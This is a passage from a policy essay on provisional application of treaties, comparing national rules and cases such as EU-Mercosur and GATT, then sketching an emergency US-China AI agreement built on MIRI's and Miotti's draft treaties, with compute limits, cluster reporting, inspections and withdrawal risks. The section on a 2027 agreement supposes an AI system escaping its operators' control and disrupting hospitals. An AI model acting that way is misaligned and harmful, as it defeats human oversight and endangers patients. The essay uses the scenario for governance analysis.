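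China may need provisional application less than countries with slower legislatures do. The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months and can ratify quickly when the leadership wants it to. China signed the Paris climate agreement on 22 April 2016, and the committee approved ratification on 3 September.

### The rules compared

The table covers treaties that would ordinarily need parliament's approval. The entry for China is partly inferred from the 1990 law.

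| Jurisdiction | Who may agree to provisional application | For which subjects | For how long | Parliamentary check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal government | Duties that existing law already allows; probably not those needing new money from parliament | No fixed limit | Must pass any necessary law first; votes before ratification |
| France | Government, exceptionally | Not agreements that affect individuals' rights and need parliament's authorisation; Article 53 may exclude more | No fixed limit, but "must remain provisional" | Votes before ratification |
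| Netherlands | Government, in compelling circumstances | Nothing that conflicts with the constitution or a statute | No fixed limit | Prompt notice and an approval bill; the Council of State reviews the reasons |
| Switzerland | Federal Council, if an important interest and urgency require it | No general exclusion; special rules for trade and customs | Ends after six months if parliament has not received the treaty | Committees of both chambers can jointly veto it |
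| United Kingdom | Ministers | Any, but they cannot change domestic law by agreement alone | No fixed limit | None under the 2010 act until ratification |
| European Union | Council, on the negotiator's proposal | Matters within EU competence | Until entry into force or termination under the agreement | No vote required by Article 218(5); Parliament's consent usually comes first for major trade deals |
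| China | Probably the State Council, for agreements it can approve itself | Unclear for treaties that conflict with legislation | No limit in the 1990 law | Standing Committee decides on ratification of important treaties |

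## What the shortcuts cost in consent and durability

Most of the governments compared above can start applying at least some treaties before their parliaments vote. Critics say that this presents parliament with a fait accompli, that states that have not ratified can leave too easily, that temporary arrangements become permanent, and that governments move quickly only by promising little. The evidence is stronger for some of these criticisms than for others.

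### Parliament and the accomplished fact

In 2026 the European Union began applying an interim trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, while the European Parliament was waiting for the Court of Justice to review it. The Commission had split the deal into two treaties in September 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Resolution seeking an opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026), the broader partnership agreement needs ratification by all 27 member states. The interim agreement covers only matters that the EU alone has power over, so it needs a qualified majority in the Council and the European Parliament's consent, but no votes in national parliaments.

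The Council authorised signature and provisional application on 9 January 2026, and the two sides signed on 17 January, according to the European Parliament's *The trade pillar of the EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement*. On 21 January, Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreements were compatible with the EU treaties. It was concerned, among other things, that the split might have changed the Council's voting rules and deprived national parliaments of their say. The request delayed Parliament's own vote on consent.

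Uruguay and Argentina ratified on 26 February. The next day, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would apply the agreement provisionally. She said that the step was only provisional and that the EU still needed the European Parliament's approval to conclude the agreement fully, according to Shelton (2026) in *EU to 'provisionally implement' controversial Mercosur deal*. President Macron of France called the move disrespectful to the European Parliament. Members who opposed the deal complained that the Commission had not waited for their vote or for the Court, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces provisional application of EU-Mercosur agreement*.

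The EU formally notified Paraguay on 23 March, according to the European Commission's *EU-Mercosur Agreement to provisionally apply from 1 May 2026* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the provisional application of the Interim Agreement on Trade* (2026) confirms the 1 May start date for all four Mercosur countries.

On 10 May Poland asked the Court to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The Court's vice-president refused the suspension on 29 September. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026), Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely before a final judgment. The decision's possible illegality was not enough to prove such damage. The vice-president also cited the Commission's powers to protect farmers, which the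 Council had included in its January decision (EEAS, *EU-Mercosur*). The order did not settle whether the Council had acted lawfully. Poland's main case and the European Parliament's request were still pending.

The legal defence of provisional application without the European Parliament's consent is fairly strong. Julian Schramm, in Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026), argues that Article 218(5) leaves the decision to the Council, which had approved provisional application before the Parliament went to court. He also cites an earlier opinion in which the Court held that the EU can conclude an agreement alone if it falls within the EU's exclusive powers. But he accepts that the Commission broke with a practice dating from 2009 of waiting for the Parliament's consent.

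The EU had broken that practice once before, for its agreement with the United Kingdom, which negotiators finished about a week before the existing arrangements expired. The Egmont Institute's *The European Parliament flexes its muscles on the EU–UK trade deal* (2021) says the European Parliament's leaders accepted an early start to prevent chaos but insisted that it "should not serve as a blueprint". The agreement also set an end date for provisional application. When Britain unilaterally extended a grace period on trade checks in Northern Ireland in March 2021, the European Parliament declined to schedule its vote. It consented in late April, just before that date.

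A government can more easily justify acting before parliament approves a treaty when a few months' delay would cause immediate harm. The Mercosur agreement had taken about 25 years to negotiate, and no existing arrangement was about to lapse. The Council's decision (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) provides for provisional application until entry into force, without a fixed end date.

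The European Parliament can still refuse consent. Dimitrakos (2026), in *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement*, expects that the Council would then have to repeal its decisions and tell the Mercosur countries that the EU would not become a party. By then, exporters will have found customers and some farmers may have changed what they produce, so refusal will be more disruptive than it would have been in January.

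Parliaments sometimes reject treaties that are already being provisionally applied. The Swiss parliament's rejection of the Zurich airport treaty ended its provisional application, but the votes against CETA in Cyprus and the French Senate did not end CETA's. The objection that provisional application undermines parliamentary consent therefore seems most serious where a government can ignore a vote against the treaty. If a negative vote ends provisional application, parliament still decides, though under more pressure.

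### Whether ratification keeps states in

A state applying a treaty provisionally can usually leave faster than one that has ratified it. The founders of the International Energy Program could leave on 60 days' notice until they ratified, but none did. Russia left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2009 after applying it provisionally, but Italy, France, Germany and the EU later left too, although they were full parties.

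Ratified arms control treaties have not always lasted either. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty had no expiry date, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, before the treaty was due to expire.

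These examples show that ratification does not guarantee durability, but they do not show whether it helps. The most systematic evidence comes from the United States. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares treaties approved by the Senate with executive agreements. His dataset contains 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, according to a summary from Cambridge University Press.

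Nyarko used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. He counted an agreement as surviving for as long as the State Department included it in its annual list of treaties in force. He estimated how likely each kind of agreement was to disappear from the list in a given year, after allowing for differences in subject, partner country, president and the political balance in Washington. Treaties lasted longer than comparable executive agreements. Nyarko attributes this to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, which a president is more likely to make for a serious commitment.

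But the list shows only whether an agreement is in force, not whether governments comply with it. An agreement can also disappear from the list because its planned term has ended. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, had a fifteen-year term and expired in December 2009. In Nyarko's data it counts as ended, just as it would if one side had withdrawn.

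The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that many American executive agreements are short by design, which undermines the result. For example, the United States made four agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967 on selling surplus farm products, changing the goods and quantities each time. A survival analysis would count four endings, although the cooperation continued throughout.

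Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random sample of 234 worldwide. The executive agreements were much more likely than the treaties to deal with uncertain conditions, such as commodity prices, and to have a fixed duration. She suggests that negotiators may choose the form to fit the problem, so the form itself may not cause the difference in lifespan.

Her objection is convincing, but it does not show that the form has no effect. Her sample is small, and she does not repeat Nyarko's analysis with intended duration included, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Edward Swaine also replied in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, and this 2019 exchange still seems to be the main research on the question.

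An agreement's legal form could be linked to how long it lasts in two ways. A president who expects an agreement to last and has broad support for it may be more willing to seek a Senate vote, in which case the vote and the agreement's durability both reflect the same commitment. The Senate process could also create commitment, because senators who have publicly supported a treaty may resist leaving it, and officials may build programmes around it. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need agreements with similar duties and intended durations, where the president chose the form for reasons unrelated to that commitment.

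The United States joined the International Energy Agency without a Senate treaty vote and has remained a member for more than fifty years, which is one reason not to rely too much on the form of approval when judging how durable a commitment will be. Legislation, a permanent agency and a continuing interest in oil security probably did more to keep the United States in than a Senate vote would have.

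Nyarko's finding also applies only indirectly to provisional application, because he compared two ways of approving agreements within one country rather than states that had ratified a treaty with states that were applying it provisionally.

### Temporary arrangements that stayed

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best-known arrangement of this kind to have lasted longer than its founders planned. In Geneva in 1947, 23 countries agreed on some 45,000 tariff concessions, covering about a fifth of world trade. They expected a proposed International Trade Organization to take over the agreement, but its charter was unfinished. The US president's authority to cut tariffs was due to lapse in June 1948, and several governments needed legislation before they could accept all of GATT's rules.

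Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, agreed to apply GATT from 1 January 1948 under a Protocol of Provisional Application. The protocol fully applied the tariff cuts and the duty not to discriminate between members. Part II of GATT, which covered matters such as import quotas, subsidies and internal taxes, applied only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Members later read this as protecting laws that existed in October 1947 and gave governments no discretion.

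The American government announced in December 1950 that it would no longer ask Congress to approve the trade organisation, and the plan collapsed. GATT could enter into force only after governments representing 85 per cent of its members' foreign trade had accepted it, and that never happened. It operated under the protocol, with similar terms for countries that joined later, until the Marrakesh agreement of 1994 created the World Trade Organization (WTO) and incorporated GATT's rules. The WTO opened on 1 January 1995, 47 years after provisional application had begun.

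The protection for older laws weakened GATT's rules. An American law of 1930 let the government impose duties on subsidised imports without showing that they had injured an American industry, though GATT would otherwise have required this proof. The United States largely kept this rule until governments negotiated a new code on subsidies in 1979. A GATT panel limited the protection in 1984, when it ruled that the protocol did not cover an American restriction on books printed abroad because Congress had set an expiry date and then postponed it.

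The WTO agreements abolished this general protection but kept an exemption for a 1920 American law that reserves shipping between American ports for ships built in the United States.

Defenders of the protocol can argue that without it there would probably still have been no fully ratified trade organisation, and perhaps no multilateral agreement at all, since the American Congress was unwilling to approve the permanent organisation. GATT's members held eight rounds of trade negotiations, and membership grew from 23 to 128. The protocol let members leave on 60 days' notice, while the agreement itself required six months. China's Nationalist government, Lebanon and Syria withdrew in the early years, but no major trading power did.

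Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has also been slow. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and the commission's staff began work in Vienna the following March on a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. The commission was to dissolve after the first conference of the treaty's parties, which cannot take place until all 44 states named in the treaty have ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, leaving nine ratifications still needed.

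The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. This is not provisional application of the whole treaty, however. Inspections of suspected test sites must wait until the treaty enters into force. Until then, even states that have ratified it owe one another only the limited duty not to defeat its purpose. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have all tested since 1996, have not signed the treaty.

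The permanent treaty may look less urgent when a temporary body provides many of its benefits. But closing the monitoring network seems unlikely to have persuaded Washington, Beijing or New Delhi to ratify. The governments holding up the treaty have reasons that concern their own weapons and those of their rivals.

A temporary body can be replaced by a permanent one on time, as the civil aviation organisation of 1945 was. Governments meeting in Chicago in late 1944 drafted a permanent convention on air travel and a separate interim agreement. The interim agreement took effect on 6 June 1945 and created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization, which had technical and advisory functions. It was to last until the convention entered into force, but for no more than three years.

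The permanent convention received its 26th ratification in March 1947 and entered into force on 4 April, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced the provisional organisation after 22 months. The three-year limit may have encouraged governments to act, but they also had an agreed permanent text from the start, and no single country could block it. The United States ratified it in 1946. GATT's founders, by contrast, were still negotiating the organisation that was meant to replace their arrangement, and GATT's most important member then abandoned that organisation.

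### Speed and weak duties

The nuclear conventions of 1986 support the criticism that governments move quickly by promising little. States could quickly accept the duty to notify because it was narrow and rarely required new laws. The provisional aviation organisation also fits this criticism, since it was mainly advisory.

Treaties applied before ratification can still impose substantial duties. GATT's tariff cuts changed what importers paid from the first months, and the Energy Charter Treaty exposed Russia to a $50 billion award, even though both treaties shielded some national laws. The founders of the International Energy Program also accepted heavy duties at once, although nobody tested the hardest ones before ratification.

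A slow procedure does not ensure strong commitments. Koremenos argues that the United States has ratified some permanent human rights treaties partly because they require little change in its conduct. Under the coffee agreements that began in 1962, importing countries helped police export quotas. She thinks these agreements, though each had a fixed term, involved a deeper commitment than the convention against racial discrimination.

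Governments seem to have been able to perform all the quick obligations with powers they already had. Even an economically painful tariff cut can be legally easy if the legislature has already delegated the power to make it. Negotiators in a hurry are therefore likely to leave out obligations that need legislation, including some of the most useful ones.

Governments can later add duties that a modest first treaty leaves out, as its supporters usually promise. After Chernobyl, it took governments eight years to follow the narrower treaties of 1986 with the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which dealt with the operation of nuclear power stations.

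### States that had no part in the drafting

A treaty can be lawful and approved by the parliament of every participating country without being acceptable to the rest of the world. The International Energy Program began with sixteen industrial countries, which was reasonable for a scheme to share their own oil, but oil exporters and poorer importers had no say in it.

Early members can also shape rules that others must later accept. GATT let newly independent countries join on terms their former rulers had accepted for them. Its founders included India, Brazil and several other developing countries, but many countries that joined later thought the agreement mainly served rich exporters. Members did not adopt a chapter on trade and development until 1965. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago aviation conference and joined ICAO only in 1970.

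Taking part in the drafting does not guarantee acceptance either. India helped negotiate the test-ban treaty but objected to the text and to being one of the 44 states that had to ratify it before it could enter into force. Other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly over India's opposition, and India never signed.

A small group of countries can reasonably start alone if its members are mainly restricting themselves. It has a weaker case if it expects outsiders to obey its rules or give up something they value. It could then offer to reopen the text on a fixed date, with full votes for countries that join before that date. This would slow later decisions, but the founders could still start immediately.

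### What safeguards can and cannot do

An expiry date is the most direct protection against a temporary arrangement that never ends. It may also make some governments more willing to join. Koremenos describes how Latin American coffee producers wanted to lock in their large export quotas in 1962, while African producers expected to grow. The two groups could agree because the terms were temporary. Brazil's share of the quotas fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one. Koremenos also doubts that the United States would have joined without an end date.

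But an expiry date can also let an unrelated quarrel end a useful arrangement. The EU and Britain both had to agree to extend the provisional application of their trade deal, and Britain was reluctant. If GATT had been due to expire after three years, its members would have had to renew it in 1951, soon after the plan for a permanent organisation collapsed. They might have done so, but a few important governments could have demanded large concessions in return.

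The power to extend provisional application matters as much as its end date. The oil agency's governing board kept Turkey's participation provisional for more than six years through repeated extensions. A stricter rule would let governments extend it once and require parliament's approval for any further extension.

Early submission to parliament protects consent better than an expiry date, but only if it leads to a vote, and the Swiss six-month limit does not require a vote. Austria goes further, as its government said in a 2012 statement published by the United Nations that it provisionally applied treaties with non-EU countries only after its parliament had approved them, to respect democratic legitimacy. This saves no time at home, but Austria still avoids waiting for other countries to ratify.

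A treaty can let some states wait for a legislative vote and others start without one if provisional application begins for each state when it notifies the others that it is ready. The EU and Mercosur used such notifications. Argentina and Uruguay had ratified before the EU announced that it would begin, so the clause allowed legislatures to vote first on the Mercosur side but not on the EU side.

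Publishing lists of the duties that governments cannot yet perform takes the least time and might have prevented much of the Yukos dispute. It also lets each parliament see what its government has promised. GATT's protocol did not require such lists at the start, and more than thirty years later governments were still arguing about which old laws it protected. A treaty could keep exceptions from lingering by making each list lapse after a few months unless the government confirms it.

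None of these safeguards fully prevents a government from continuing to apply a treaty provisionally after parliament rejects it. To prevent this, national law or the treaty would have to require the government to send notice ending its provisional application within a fixed period after the rejection.

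## An emergency AI agreement: which duties could begin at signature

Governments that wanted an AI agreement within weeks of an accident could start from one signed treaty and two drafts by private researchers. None of the three provides for provisional application. Many of their duties also depend on what companies do, so a government could be bound by them before it had the legal power to carry them out.

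### The treaty that countries have signed

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, consent to be bound, according to the news site Eunews. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China had not signed, and only the European Union had consented to be bound.

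The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), twenty months after it opened for signature. Members of the European Parliament had consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April. The convention needs five consents to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its consent counts only towards the total of five. Even if the four missing consents had all arrived at the start of December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before March 2027, two and a half years after it opened.

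Applying this convention provisionally would do little in an AI emergency. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that developers have not yet made available, which would usually include a dangerous training run. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but does not require it to impose one. Article 25 would be the most useful provision after an accident, and governments could agree to apply it early. Under it, parties exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

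### Two drafts of a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps developers count to measure a run's size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval. The ban is strict enough to cover the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which used about three times the 10²⁴ limit.

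The draft counts several deadlines from its entry into force but does not specify how it enters into force. MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles, and none deals with signature, ratification or provisional application. If governments adopted the text unchanged, the default rule of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every negotiating state would have to consent before the agreement entered into force. That would be harmless if only the United States and China negotiated, since neither would want to be bound without the other. If a dozen more governments took part, the agreement would not enter into force until the slowest parliament had approved it.

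The missing clause also affects the deadlines. Each party would have 120 days from entry into force to register its clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. If entry into force took fourteen months, as it did for the IEP Agreement, the registers would be due about eighteen months after signature.

MIRI's proposed agreement does allow quick changes once it is running. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of its technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that the rules cover, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Another paragraph gives each member a veto over all the technical body's decisions, so it is unclear whether either country could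 cancel an emergency change before the thirty days end.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen members. An emergency change stays in force if a majority of those present and voting accept it, so no single government could end it. This version gives the agency more independence, but Washington and Beijing would find it harder to accept.

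In either version, the thirty-day power would help governments keep the rules up to date but would not make the original rules take effect any sooner. American courts might also refuse to enforce the changes, as the court in Washington did with decisions under the Montreal Protocol.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. His text includes full final clauses, which require ratification and bring the treaty into force 60 days after the second instrument reaches the UN Secretary-General. Any two countries could therefore start the treaty, even if they own hardly any AI chips. The Notification Convention started in a similar way, with one nuclear-power country among its three parties.

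Miotti limited the hardest duties so that parties could accept them quickly. Parties would report their own large concentrations of hardware and join a hotline, but on inspections they would only promise to negotiate in good faith. The text needs more careful definitions. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train large models at lower precision, so a literal reading would exclude much of the computation the text is meant to limit. MIRI's later draft avoids this by counting operations in any format.

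### What the four governments could do under existing law

An emergency agreement could contain five duties from these drafts: notifying other governments of incidents, running a network of contacts, reporting large computing clusters, halting training above a threshold and admitting foreign inspectors. The executives of the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom have very different powers to perform these duties. What follows about China is partly inference.

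All four could notify others of an incident they know about. An American president can pass a warning to a foreign government without new legislation, which was an assumption behind the 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents. Learning of an incident is harder. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade news site. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. A treaty deadline should therefore run from the moment the national government learns of an incident.

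Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that protects it, so the agreement would need a confidentiality clause from the first day. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators to report serious cases within hours. British ministers can share what they know, but much of their information about advanced models comes from companies that cooperate voluntarily with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the models.

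Setting up a contact network is the easiest duty to begin at signature. Each government names an office, staffs it around the clock and tests the line. This requires no action from companies and no change in the law.

Reporting large clusters is harder because companies own most of them. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could probably revive the requirement if Congress has kept the act's temporary powers in force, though no court has ruled on this use of them.

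MIRI's draft sets its limit at 16 H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025. This is about one six-thousandth of Biden's limit and would cover well-funded university laboratories. An administration would have a much weaker legal case for demanding reports at this lower limit under a mobilisation law.

A government that can lawfully collect the data may need separate authority to send it abroad. The American Trade Secrets Act bars federal officials from disclosing companies' confidential information unless a law authorises it. Congress authorised disclosure for the oil programme, with conditions, in the 1975 energy act. Without a similar statute, a president could safely give China national totals, but probably not a list of the chips' owners and locations.

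The EU already requires developers of large models to document the computation they used, and requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report on their energy use, but neither rule produces an inventory of chips. British ministers would need legislation to compel reports, though the few companies with very large sites might provide them voluntarily. China's government could probably order its companies to report and then decide what to release.

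The power to halt training divides the four most sharply:

- The president can stop training that the federal government itself runs or pays for. Emergency economic powers reach dealings with a foreign interest, which an American company training a model on its own American chips may not have. After the tariff ruling, it would be risky to read a general power to halt training into an old statute, so Congress would have to act.
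- China's State Council could probably impose a halt by administrative order. It also has informal influence over companies that the other governments lack.
- The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market if it finds a serious risk. This keeps a dangerous model from customers but does not clearly stop anyone from training one.
- British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which may prohibit specified activities. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers must also show that an emergency is happening or about to happen, so a precautionary halt might not qualify.

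Foreign inspection needs the most preparation. Governments can open their own facilities and companies can invite inspectors in, but compulsory entry to private property would need legislation in the United States and Britain, comparable to the acts they passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain passed its act in 1996, and the United States passed one in 1998 with rules on warrants for inspections. In the EU, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model, but letting a foreign government's inspectors into a data centre would depend mainly on the member states. In China, inspection could conflict with statutes on data and state secrets, which would bring the agreement before the Standing Committee.

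| Duty | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Now, for what the government knows | Now | Now, with a confidentiality arrangement | Now, for what the government knows |
| Contact network | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| Reporting large clusters | Totals and perhaps the largest sites; company details need Congress | Probably now | Partial data only | Voluntary reports; compulsion needs legislation |
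| Halt to training | Government projects now; companies need an act of Congress | Probably now, by State Council order | Can keep a model off the market | Emergency regulations, for 30 days at a time |
| Foreign inspection | Government sites, or with a company's consent | Government sites; others may need the Standing Committee | Mostly for member states | Government sites, or with a company's consent |

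MIRI proposes a similar order for political reasons: the United States and China would first set up secure channels and share information about their systems, then test verification methods, and only then accept binding limits. The early steps require the least trust and evidently also the least legislation.

### An agreement signed on 31 March 2027

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an AI system in an American data centre escapes its operators' control and disrupts hospitals in several countries, including China, before engineers shut it down. The American and Chinese governments sign an agreement on 31 March.

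The United States and China sign two documents, an approach similar to the layering used in 1974. A short notification agreement covers incidents and contacts and enters into force on signature. The US president signs it under his own authority over communications with foreign governments, and the State Council approves the text for China. A longer agreement covers computing clusters, training and inspections. The two governments apply it provisionally, under a limitation clause, until their legislatures approve it.

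The example's schedule for declaring clusters comes from MIRI's draft, which suggests that governments declare the largest sites within ten days and those above 10,000 H100s within another thirty.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Duty to notify begins and contact offices open; both governments stop their own training above the threshold | Existing executive powers |
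| 10 April | Each government lists the duties it cannot yet perform and reports its sites above 100,000 H100s | Limitation clause; American company details only as the law allows |
| 30 April | Congress has the texts and an explanation of the president's legal authority | Monthly report under the Case-Zablocki Act |
| 10 May | Reports on sites above 10,000 H100s | Limitation clause |
| 30 May | Deadline to ask each legislature for missing powers | Duty under the agreement |
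| 29 July | Full register, 120 days after signature | New legislation, at least in the United States |
| One week after both confirm their powers | Halt to private training and compulsory inspections begin | An act of Congress; approval by the Standing Committee |
| 27 September | Provisional application ends unless both sides extend it | 180-day limit in the agreement |

China might be ready well before the United States. Its Standing Committee could approve the agreement in April or June. Congress would need to pass a statute that names the agreement, defines the forbidden training, authorises the transfer of company data and sets rules for inspectors. It might do so within weeks of a frightening accident, or still be holding hearings in September.

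### The clauses in plain words

The longer agreement could say:

1. This agreement applies provisionally from the day both governments sign it. The halt to private training and the inspection rules begin for both governments on the same day, one week after the second of them confirms that its law allows it to enforce them.
2. By 10 April, each government publishes a list of the duties it cannot yet perform and names the law, or the missing legal power, that prevents it. It owes every duty that is not on the list. It may shorten the list but not add to it, and a law passed after signature is no excuse.
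3. By 30 May, each government asks its legislature for the powers it lacks.
4. Provisional application ends on 27 September 2027. The governments may extend it once, for 180 days, if both legislatures agree. If either legislature rejects the agreement, its government gives notice within 14 days.
5. Either government may end provisional application on 60 days' written notice. Until the notice runs out, it keeps reporting and keeps its declared sites open to any monitoring that has begun.
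6. A government may use the information it receives only to respond to an incident or to check compliance. It may not pass the information to companies. These limits continue after the agreement ends, and each government then destroys the site details it holds, except those it needs for an incident still under investigation.

The second clause refers to a "missing legal power", which settles in advance the point on which the Dutch courts disagreed in the Yukos case. A list of three or four duties is also short enough to prepare in ten days.

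The fourth clause limits how long the president can rely on an agreement that Congress has not approved. With one extension, provisional application would end on 25 March 2028 at the latest, a year after signature. But a slow or divided Congress could let a useful arrangement lapse. The notification agreement would continue because it is a separate document that is fully in force.

The last clause is the hardest to enforce. Nobody can check that an intelligence agency has deleted a list of data centres, and officials cannot forget what they have read. In practice, states can protect themselves by exchanging the least sensitive information first and in equal batches.

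### Halting before a rival does

A government loses little by starting a duty early if the duty benefits it whatever other countries do. A country that filled its oil reserves before its partners did still had the oil, but a country that halts AI training first gains nothing comparable if its rival carries on.

MIRI's draft includes a rough estimate from 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States alone provisionally applied a 180-day halt, it could lose its entire lead by the time the halt expired. The estimate may be wrong by some months in either direction, but an American negotiator would have to take it seriously. MIRI accepts that its agreement would give up the American lead and considers this better than a race.

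The same-day rule in the first clause removes the risk that one side halts alone under the treaty, but it also delays the halt until both legislatures have acted. A government that fears another accident within weeks may find that delay unacceptable. The two governments could then each ask their leading companies to pause voluntarily for a month, but neither could enforce the pause if a company refused.

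An agreement between two countries also leaves others free to continue developing AI. MIRI's researchers expected that if the United States and China both halted, the next closest developers would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. That would be enough time to bring in other governments through an ordinary treaty, so provisional application matters most between the United States and China.

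### Checking compliance in the first months

At signature, each government would have to rely mostly on its own intelligence services to find the other side's chips. MIRI's researchers think these services can easily find sites with 100,000 H100s and can probably track those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. One advantage of reporting the largest sites first is that the other side can check those reports. MIRI also warns that a staged start gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

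A government can know where the chips are without knowing what they are doing. Measurements of power and network traffic help, and inspectors can confirm that a site is switched off. Secure mechanisms on the chips themselves would be more convenient, but MIRI cites an estimate that they would take two to five years, with less secure versions possible within months. For most of the 180 days, a government that wanted real assurance would need people inside the other country's data centres. Admitting them is the duty that requires the most legislation.

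Inspection on request would come too late to stop a forbidden run at the largest sites. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. MIRI's draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, so the run could finish before they arrive. Records and equipment might still reveal it afterward, but stopping it would require continuous monitoring.

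Another weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The fifteen-member variant requires only a majority.

### Leaving with the other side's secrets

A government could apply the agreement provisionally, learn where its rival keeps its chips, and leave. Miotti's proposal requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and MIRI's requires twelve. MIRI's also requires the departing state to remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. No US president could credibly promise to do this before Congress had voted, because the chips belong to private companies and the government would owe them compensation.

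The 60-day notice period in the example is a compromise and would not prevent a quick breakout. At the rate used above, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about twelve days. A government could give notice, comply fully for 60 days and finish such a run within two weeks of leaving, and a longer notice period would only delay this.

The notice gives the other side time to respond by resuming its own training, tightening export controls or trying to persuade its partner to stay. That time is useful if inspectors remain on site until the last day, but much less so if the arrangement consists only of declarations, because a government planning to leave could start a training run before giving notice.

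A ratified treaty has the same weakness to some degree. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons and accepted the sanctions that followed. But ratification comes with national laws, trained inspectors and monitoring equipment, which make it harder to prepare a breakout unnoticed. A provisional halt would start without most of them, so it seems best suited to a short pause when both sides already want to stop.

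### A Security Council resolution instead

The UN Security Council could impose duties faster than any treaty could. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, if it finds a threat to the peace, it can bind every member state without requiring them to sign or ratify anything. It needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets.

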